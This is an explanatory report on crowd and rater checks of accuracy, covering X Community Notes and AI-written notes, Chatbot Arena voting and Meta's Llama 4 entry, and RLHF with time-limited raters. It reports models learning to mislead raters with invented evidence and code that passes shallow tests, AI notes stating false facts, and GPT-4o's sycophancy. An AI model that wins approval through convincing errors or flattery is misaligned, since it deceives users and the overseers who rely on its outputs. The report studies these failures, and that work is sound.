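Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often reward fluent style over factual rigour. That would fit the psychology of easy reading, but their data don't show it, because they didn't measure how fluent the notes were or compare polished and plain versions of the same note. Raters may have approved a badly sourced note because they already knew the correction was true, liked its conclusion, or recognised the name of the source. Many probably didn't open the link. Human contributors also wrote the notes within a 280-character limit, which leaves little room for impressive prose.

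The checks may have failed some good notes. GPT-4.1 received only one passage of 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) from each source, which software had picked for its similarity to the post rather than to the note. If the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page, the note could look unsupported. A note also failed if it distorted any one of its sources, so notes with more links had more chances to fail. Notes rated helpful averaged 2.1 links and the others 1.4, so this rule probably lowered the helpful notes' pass rate more.

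Three graduate students reviewed 100 of GPT-4.1's decisions on each of the first two checks. Their majority view matched the model's on all 100 relevance decisions and 99 of the correctness decisions. But the students were asked whether the model's reasoning was acceptable given the same short passages it had seen, so they could catch a misreading of a passage but not a badly chosen passage.

The helpfulness check adds little independent evidence, because HealthJudge was trained on raters' own verdicts. Wu and colleagues point out that their procedure also rejects nearly all the notes that the crowd rejected, but without HealthJudge, 44% of those notes would have passed.

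The 73% and the 97.5% from the vaccine audit are compatible because Ayers's team asked whether a note was true, while Wu and colleagues mainly asked whether a passage from its source supported it. A true note with a poor link passes the first test but fails the second. Such a note doesn't mislead readers about the facts, but raters who approve it without opening the link would also approve a false note with an equally poor link.

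Wu and colleagues also had AI models write notes for the same posts. When OpenAI's o3 used the sources that people had chosen, 87.7% of its notes on the "helpful" half of the posts passed checks for relevance and correctness, against 75.2% of the human notes. This comparison favours the AI, because o3 wrote its notes from the same passages that GPT-4.1 then checked them against, while people could draw on the whole page. In a fairer comparison, o3 did its own search, and three annotators who didn't know which note was which preferred its note in 87 of 100 pairs. They judged neutrality and helpfulness as well as accuracy, so we can't tell how much accuracy affected their preference.

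Researchers could test for an effect of fluency fairly simply by writing a polished and a plain version of each note, with identical claims and links, and showing each rater one version at random. If raters approved inaccurate notes more often when they were polished, Wu and colleagues would be right.

### The "No Kings" note and other false AI notes

In October 2025 an AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video to 2017. The video showed large crowds in Boston at that month's "No Kings" protests. CJR reports that X never published the note and that only some users could see the draft. Screenshots spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on the claim in a post he later deleted. People accused MSNBC of manipulation before the BBC and NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, confirmed that the video was new. The AI writer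 eventually corrected itself and included a screenshot of its mistake.

X's publication rule worked here, but it controls only what X displays under a post. Readers can mistake a screenshot of a draft for a finding by Community Notes. A NewsGuard editor said this was the first time she could remember a false claim spreading from a note that hadn't yet been fully rated. AI writers may make this more common, since they can propose far more drafts than people.

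CJR also found AI notes that got basic facts about Donald Trump wrong. One said an incident in September 2025 happened after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, and another called Trump a "private citizen". Raters voted against publishing either.

Crowds catch some false AI notes, even ones that are confidently worded and name a news source. But the errors about who was president were unusually easy to catch, because almost any rater would have known the answer. The No Kings case is weaker evidence, because a note can stay unpublished for lack of ratings. CJR found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September 2025, by people and AI alike, were still unrated.

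### False posts without notes

*X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, says NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims it counted on X before the US midterm elections had no note. One of the posts claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. At least four of the false claims came from Elon Musk, X's owner, and none of those had a note.

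The percentage seems to describe posts rather than claims. Thirteen posts had notes, which implies a total of about 188 posts. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard was tracking 27 claims, which appeared 382 times across 12 platforms, so many of the 188 posts must have made the same claims. If raters couldn't agree on one claim, every post that made it could go without a note. The reports also don't specify how many of the posts without notes had a proposed note that failed and how many had no proposed note.

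The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for its report *Rated Not Helpful* (2024). VOA reports that 209 of them, or 74%, had accurate notes that X didn't show to all users. Those 209 posts had 2.2 billion views. Someone had written a correction for each of them, but it failed at the rating stage.

### Claims that are hard to check

Some notes fail because too few people rate them. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025. For each post, contributors had proposed at least one note calling it misleading. The researchers showed the posts, without their notes, to 382 Americans from an online survey panel, who rated how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to fact-check.

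Only 6.9% of the posts had a published note, which happens to match NewsGuard's figure. The rate was 9.3% for posts that participants considered easiest to check and 5.0% for those they considered hardest. Posts that were both hard to check and fairly believable, which are the most like fluent errors, had the lowest rate, at 4.6%.

Contributors proposed as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but fewer people rated the notes on hard claims. Each extra point of difficulty on the five-point scale was associated with 6.5 fewer ratings for the leading note, compared with an average of 69. Most of the drop was in "helpful" ratings. Raters were no more likely to call the note incorrect when the claim was harder, but they complained slightly more often that it missed key points.

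Wack and colleagues attribute this to raters' unwillingness to make the effort. Raters may also have stayed away because they knew they couldn't judge the claim, which is better than guessing from how the note reads. If so, their restraint leaves hard claims without notes but helps keep published notes accurate. It would also help explain why Ayers's team found so few errors among notes that mostly dealt with obvious falsehoods.

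The study's survey participants weren't Community Notes raters, and the two people who judged each post agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Such noise usually weakens a measured relationship, so the real effect of difficulty may be larger. Some of the posts also may not have deserved a note. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 classified 16.9% of all the posts as true, though harder posts weren't significantly more likely to be classified that way. Difficulty explains only a small part of the coverage problem, because more than 90% of even the easiest posts had no published note.

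### Why the consensus rule leaves gaps

Raters can also disagree about claims that are easy to check. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta reports that users wrote fifty notes to correct an obviously false rumour that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. All fifty failed because raters couldn't agree on verifiable facts.

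The scoring rule makes this predictable. In the simplified two-camp example used earlier, a note that 90% of one camp finds helpful still needs at least 50% of the other camp to find it helpful, even before the penalty for having few ratings. When a rumour makes one camp look good, an accurate correction may never get that much support from that camp, however many people rate it.

In exchange, X gets notes that people on both sides are more likely to accept. The NewsGuard editor told CJR that people who are sceptical of fact-checkers tend to give Community Notes more weight. This is a benefit, since a correction that half the audience dismisses as partisan may not do much good, but it doesn't help readers of posts that never get a note.

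Consensus also takes time. For health posts, Wu and colleagues found that a median of 10.4 hours passed before someone wrote the first note, and another 7.2 hours before that note got a verdict. Wack and colleagues cite an estimate that notes attached within 12 hours of posting cut later reposts by about half, while those attached after 47 hours have little effect.

A published note can also disappear if it loses its "helpful" status. CJR's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that was rated helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. The operator of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about a day later it lost its status. We can't be sure the appeal caused this, but CJR found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another made similar requests.

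X could publish more notes by lowering the threshold. The benefit would depend on how many of the notes now held back are accurate, and the election count suggests that many are. A lower threshold would also let through more false notes that appeal mainly to one side.

### An audit of AI-written notes

No independent team seems to have published an accuracy audit of AI-written notes that raters found helpful, and X doesn't seem to have published one by professional reviewers either. The large studies of AI writers measured raters' approval. The R Street Institute found that every AI note had at least one link, compared with 87.8% of human notes, but a link doesn't show that the linked page supports the note. It also found that, among notes that received a verdict, two AI accounts had only 32% and 46% judged favourably, compared with an AI average of 89%. Those two accounts may have made more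 factual mistakes or written more unnecessary notes.

A good audit would work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers draw AI-written and human-written notes at random from the same posts, including notes that raters approved, notes they rejected and notes that never got a verdict.
2. They hide who wrote each note and what happened to it, and save copies of the linked pages.
3. Fact-checkers who know the subject decide whether the note is true.
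4. They read the linked pages in full and decide, as a separate question, whether those pages support the note.

Including rejected notes would show how often raters approve inaccurate notes, and adding undecided ones would show how many accurate corrections the current threshold blocks.

The audit wouldn't have to be large to reveal a serious problem. If 10% of approved AI notes were false, a sample of 205, like the one Ayers's team used, would contain about 20 of them. Detecting a smaller difference between AI and human notes would take a larger sample. If 5% of AI notes and 2.5% of human notes were false, researchers would need about 900 approved notes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking them at 25 minutes per note would take 750 hours. X's own system alone produces enough approved notes in a month for such a sample.

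Reviewers would also need a category for notes with nothing to check. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. Many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of correcting a claim. Outsiders couldn't run the full audit on those platforms because Meta publishes only the notes rated helpful.

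## Chatbot Arena: public votes between model answers

AI companies advertise their positions on Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers from different models. The rankings are probably right about large differences between models, but a single vote is weak evidence of which answer is more accurate.

The site began in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

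### How votes become ratings

A visitor types in any question and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. After the visitor votes, the site reveals the models' names and picks new models for the next question, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). In the design that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a voter who can't choose a winner can click "tie" or "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings, so a company's reputation shouldn't affect them.

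Only the person who asked the question votes on the two answers, so each pair of answers on Arena gets one vote, while a Reddit post may get thousands. The averaging that makes the jury theorem work happens across different questions, so no crowd checks any particular answer.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If models A and B have strengths $a$ and $b$, then

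$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{b-a}}$$

Developers usually use the same formula in RLHF, but to compare two outputs instead of two models. Arena chooses the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Only differences between strengths matter, since adding the same number to every model's strength doesn't change any prediction.

The published scores use a larger scale, borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. To convert a gap in points to a difference in strength, we multiply it by $\ln(10)/400$, or about 0.00576. A lead of 100 points is a difference of 0.576, so the stronger model should win $1/(1+e^{-0.576})$, or 64%, of the battles that have a winner. Other gaps work the same way:

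| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model can therefore be several places higher than another and still lose almost half of their battles.

### Subtracting length and formatting

In August 2024 the site's operators introduced "style control" because some rankings looked wrong to them. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of each answer to the formula: its length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

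$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b+\gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length of A's answer} - \text{length of B's answer}}{\text{length of A's answer} + \text{length of B's answer}}$$

Dividing by the total length makes $z$ small for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) and large for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). The number $\gamma$, which the regression estimates from all the battles, measures how strongly voters favour the longer answer when the models are equally strong.

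Suppose that A and B each win half of their battles, but A's answers are always twice as long, so $z$ is 1/3. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, length adds 0.3 to A's side. The even split then implies that A is otherwise weaker by 0.3, so style control puts A about 52 points below B.

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models in the new ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama-3.1-405B reached third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

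Style control can adjust only for features that software can count. If two answers are identical except that one gives the wrong year for a battle, all four features are the same. A confident tone or an invented statistic also needn't add headers or bold text. The operators later extended the method to emoji and positive tone, which might account for some flattery, but Arena's *sentiment control* warns that positive answers may also tend to be better.

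Subtracting the effect of length may also remove credit that a model deserves, because working through a maths problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the results.

Some biases in the votes have nothing to do with the answers. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in these battles voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases with extra terms in the regression.

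### Citations in Search Arena

A citation should help a voter check an answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) tested whether voters prefer answers whose citations support the text or just answers with more citations. They opened a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, and collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. To find out whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues retrieved the pages cited in about 800 conversations. An AI model split each answer into claims and labelled each cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then added the count of each label to the Bradley-Terry regression.

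Voters seem to have rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations about equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. A one-unit advantage in either type, on the study's normalised scale, raises an answer's expected win rate from 50% to about 57% if the two answers are otherwise evenly matched. Contradicting citations had no statistically significant effect on votes, though they were presumably rare enough that the study could have missed one.

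These are correlations, and voters may prefer answers with many citations for other reasons. Those answers contain more claims, and voters on the site like longer answers. "Irrelevant" also covers some near misses, such as a page on a related subject or a claim that goes slightly beyond its source. But voters who opened the links would presumably show some preference for pages that supported the text, and they showed almost none. Wiki Education found the same kind of faulty citations in AI-written Wikipedia articles.

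Voters favored longer answers less strongly on simple factual questions (length coefficient 0.156) than overall (0.334). This is mildly encouraging, but it may only mean that people want shorter answers to simple questions.

### Comparing votes with expert judgments

Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models to compare voters with experts. The experts, Berkeley graduate students, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They were told to check facts carefully with a search engine or other sources, and took three to five minutes per battle.

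| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

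Chiang and colleagues consider the agreement between voters and experts high, and attribute the remaining disagreement mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That explanation fits the battles against Llama, where the experts agreed with each other much more than with the voters. It fits the battles against GPT-3.5 less well, because there expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1.

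The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because voters and experts usually preferred GPT-4-Turbo. If voters choose it 81.2% of the time and an expert independently chooses it 89.4% of the time, they will agree in about 75% of battles by chance. Voters and expert 1 actually agreed in 72.8%. In the other three comparisons, voters agreed with an expert 5 to 12 percentage points more often than this calculation predicts. The calculation ignores ties. If there were many, chance agreement would be lower, and the observed agreement would be stronger evidence that voters judge well.

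So individual votes poorly predict which answers the experts would prefer, but voters and experts agree that GPT-4-Turbo is better than the other two models. The votes also understate its lead. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Llama corresponds to a lead of about 250 points among voters and 330 to 370 among experts. We would expect this difference if voters miss some of Llama's errors.

Three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters on 68% of them. Guessing would give 50%. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who asked knows what they really wanted, so some disagreement is reasonable.

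Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI models, reports much worse results. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The voter could have calculated in a minute that the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area (117 square inches against 64).

The 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge has a commercial interest in showing that free public votes are bad, and doesn't explain how it selected the votes or counted ties. If there were no ties, random votes would disagree with Surge's judgments half the time, so the figure would mean that the real votes matched those judgments no better than chance.

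None of these comparisons reports how often voters chose the false answer when only one of the two was false. We would need that number to say how well voters catch fluent errors.

### How wrong votes can produce a roughly right ranking

The operators don't present votes as a test of truth. LMArena describes human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex", and many of the questions have no single right answer. Only 19.3% of the questions in Search Arena were simple factual ones. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or creative writing, where the user's preference matters a lot. Visitors also bring their own questions, whereas the questions in a fixed test may end up in a model's training data.

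There is some evidence that votes also follow accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in 544 ordinary battles, with the citations hidden. Voters had no clear preference overall, but on simple factual questions they preferred the version with search. They may have noticed that it was right more often, or just liked its exact dates and figures.

The rankings are also fairly stable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share of wins showed no trend in 2024. Voters either expected more or noticed more flaws over time, but the votes don't show whether those flaws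 were factual.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that an average model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Newer models generally did better on objective tests as well, so rankings based on votes and rankings based on tests must agree to some extent.

This agreement doesn't require voters to catch errors. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B. In 95% of their battles, neither answer contains a fluent error, and A wins 65% of those. In the other 5%, B's answer contains a fluent error and A's is correct, but voters prefer B's answer 60% of the time. A still wins 63.75% of all battles and correctly ranks above B, with a lead of 98 rating points. If voters had caught every error, A would have led by 121.

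Now suppose that A and B are equally good in the 95% of battles without a fluent error. If voters caught every error, A would lead by 17 points. Because voters mostly prefer the false answers, A instead trails by about 3. Missed errors are therefore most likely to change the order of closely matched models, which is often the order companies most want to know.

A model that knows more usually also explains things better and follows instructions more closely, so voters who respond only to clear explanations will still rank most models in roughly the right order of accuracy. This no longer holds if a company makes its model's answers more appealing without making them more accurate.

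### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Simon Willison quotes in *llama 4*, advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score ranked second, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), but the experimental version wasn't the one that people could download.

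After complaints, the operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten the rules.

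Meta replied that it tests many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised models, and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental" on the site. When the operators added the public version, it came 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

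Nobody seems to have compared the two versions' accuracy on the same questions, so we can't say that voters preferred the less accurate one. The chat version may really have been more helpful, but it seems unlikely that tuning a model for conversation gave it enough extra knowledge to explain a 30-place difference in rank. Training directly on a reward drawn from Arena votes would push a model in the same direction.

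### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the site gave large companies an unfair advantage. Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and companies could withhold disappointing scores. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them tune models to the kinds of questions its visitors ask. According to a passage Willison quoted, the study began after its authors submitted their own model, Aya Expanse, and noticed that it appeared in fewer battles than commercial models.

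Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and collects 1,000 votes on each. Each score then has a standard error of roughly 11 points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, so publishing only that one gains the company about 22 points.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, saying that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes come in. The rough calculation above gives 14 points for that case, so the operators seem to be right that luck adds only a little.

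The site's operators also had a good answer to the paper's most striking number, a relative improvement of up to 112% from training on the site's data. That figure comes from ArenaHard, a test with 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain among human voters. On fairness, the operators replied that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024.

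If voters really like some of the 27 variants more than others, private testing also gives the company an advantage that new votes won't remove, because it can release the most popular one. LMArena considers this a good thing, because the site "helps providers identify their best models". That is true for questions of taste, but on factual questions, choosing the most popular variant also favours any variant whose errors voters don't notice.

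Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Scores from private testing are preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4, but companies can still test many variants privately and release the one voters like best.

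Arena has also started to measure some things without relying on votes alone. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to repeat a request. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which measures failures in agents' work, including unauthorised actions and false attribution.

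## Time-limited raters: what happens when a model is trained on their approval

A company that releases whichever chatbot variant Arena's voters like best is choosing between finished models. RLHF applies the same kind of selection to a model's individual answers, many thousands of times. If raters approve some wrong answers because they have no time to check them, the trained model is more likely to keep giving those wrong answers than ones the raters would catch.

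The arithmetic behind this worry is simple and hard to dispute, but the experimental evidence is weaker. The best-known experiment found a large effect using a seriously flawed training set-up, so we don't know how large the effect is in ordinary training.

### Selecting for approval

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% are plainly wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Raters approve 85% of the right answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 80% of the convincingly wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they approve 510 right ones, 60 plain errors and 80 convincing errors. If the developers keep only these 650, the share of right answers rises from 60% to about 78%. But the share of errors that are convincing also rises, from 25% (100 of 400) to 57% (80 of 140).

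Training repeats this selection. The model writes answers, shifts towards the ones that scored well, and writes new ones. If each round works like the first, the mix changes as follows:

| | Right | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Convincing share of errors | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| After one round | 78% | 9% | 12% | 57% | 54% |
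| After two rounds | 85% | 2% | 13% | 84% | 71% |
| After three rounds | 87% | 1% | 12% | 96% | 77% |

Training on approval is clearly worth doing here, since it makes the model right much more often. The raters' false approval rate more than doubles because the errors they could catch have mostly gone, not because the raters have become worse.

The outcome is worse if raters approve convincing errors more often than right answers. If they approve 90% of convincing errors instead of 80%, the share of these errors keeps growing and reaches 23% of all answers after ten rounds. Such a preference is plausible, since lay readers in the medical study by Shekar and colleagues accepted low-accuracy AI answers more often than doctors' answers.

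Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the general case. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives an answer $y$ with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's approval rate, $\beta = 1$ gives exactly one round of the example above and $\beta = 3$ gives three.

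Shapira and colleagues prove that an unwanted trait becomes more common exactly when answers with the trait have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than answers without it. In the first round of the example, this average is the approval rate. Raters approve 80% of convincing errors and about 63% of other answers, so convincing errors become more common. By the third round, nearly all the other answers are correct, and raters approve slightly more than 80% of those, so convincing errors start to decline.

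Their own subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeable answers to stop sycophancy from rising. This works only if software can recognise agreement. A similar penalty for fluent errors would require software that recognises the errors, and developers who had such software would hardly need the raters.

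### An experiment from 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They used models of about 7 billion parameters, which are now very old, so the experiment is best read as history, though it is still unusual in having both human raters and ground truth.

The study used two kinds of task. In the first, from a dataset called QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answer. In the second, from a dataset called APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

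Wen and colleagues trained the models with three different rewards:

- For the passage questions, one reward model imitated people who had judged similar arguments in an earlier study.
- A second reward model for the same questions learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, raters had checked programs by writing two or three simple tests of their own, so this was meant to stand in for their approval.

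The raters were reasonably well qualified. For the passages, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programs, they recruited 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. The researchers had screened out applicants who did badly or carelessly on practice items. Raters had three minutes per question and could consult the passage as they worked. For each program, they had ten minutes and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

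| | Questions, reward from earlier raters | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| False approval rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

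Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The paper's summary gives the rises in false approval as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong answers than before, and with the first reward they did worse than chance.

Adding raters would have made this worse. If all the wrong answers were equally hard to judge, a majority of 11 independent raters would have rejected about 73% of them before training with the first reward and about 15% after.

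Wen and colleagues compared false approval only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Since each passage question had two possible answers, the model gave the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. Raters also put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both conditions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer with the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

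### What the convincing errors looked like

The passage model invented evidence before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, but afterwards they looked like scholarship. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals. The trained model defended the wrong answer with long quotations full of named economists, dates and sums of money. A rater agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

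The trained model also contradicted itself less. In one case the original model began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, and the rater noticed. The trained model argued for a single wrong answer from start to finish. In other cases it selected real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even a rater who looked them up.

In the programming task, the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's often passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One program that passed them all passed only 26.8% of the dataset's own tests, while the original model's program, which the rater had rejected, passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters gave up reading it and relied on their tests. It also made fewer of the mistakes that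 programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone. Training reinforces whatever gets rewarded, and a program that passes easy tests gets rewarded whether or not it handles the hard cases.

### Objections and a failed replication

The three-minute limit let raters check only parts of a passage, since most people would need about 15 minutes just to read one. More time would surely have helped, because people without a time limit had produced the correct answers. But companies use ratings from many people who spend less than three minutes, and Chatbot Arena doesn't require visitors to check anything.

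Model size matters too, though it isn't obvious whether larger models mislead raters more or less. A stronger model can earn approval by being right, which reduces the incentive to mislead, but its wrong answers are presumably more convincing.

The most serious objection concerns the rewards. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had set out to build on the experiment, report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that its code cut the passages off so early that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't tell whether it was right. A model trained this way has little to gain from accuracy. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

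They then fixed the set-up for one of the three cases, the passage questions with the reward from Arena votes. Both models got the whole passage, a newer model (Llama 3.1) replaced Llama 2, and the model had to reason before answering. Its instructions also described a system that marked which quotations appeared in the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

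Chandna and colleagues then put the cut-off passages back but kept the other changes. The model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the original result depended on more than the missing text, and it may not carry over to other models or prompts.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real raters with little time can't check long texts either. That is a fair description of many raters, but the paper doesn't mention that the passages were missing and presents its training as standard practice. A reward model that can't see the passage is also more limited than a rater who has three minutes to look at it.

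The experiment's finding about human raters still holds after the critique. Raters who had the passage in front of them approved the same wrong answers much more often once the arguments had improved. But the critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such arguments. In the one repaired case, RLHF mostly produced right answers instead.

Chandna and colleagues didn't show the repaired model's answers to human raters, so we don't know how convincing its remaining errors were. A rise in accuracy doesn't settle this, because in the selection example accuracy rises from 60% to 87% while the false approval rate more than doubles. They also didn't retrain the programming model. Its training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But most of the problems were complete, so the programming result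 is probably the more trustworthy one.

Wen and colleagues ran another experiment that supports their explanation. They trained models on true correctness instead of imitated approval. A model writing a program, for example, was rewarded only if the program passed every test. Correctness then rose, and false approval rose much less.

A result from the following year is consistent with the original experiment. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a set of marketplace tasks, it also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with literally true statements). The study measured misleading language rather than errors that raters missed, so its results don't show how the false approval rate changed.

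### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback from a product's own users has misled people in practice. The clearest public case showing that optimising for approval can make a deployed model behave badly is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

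The update had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed the new reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's checks before release largely shared the flaw in the reward. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the model, as expected of one that had learned to please them. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but this was the only warning. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

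OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
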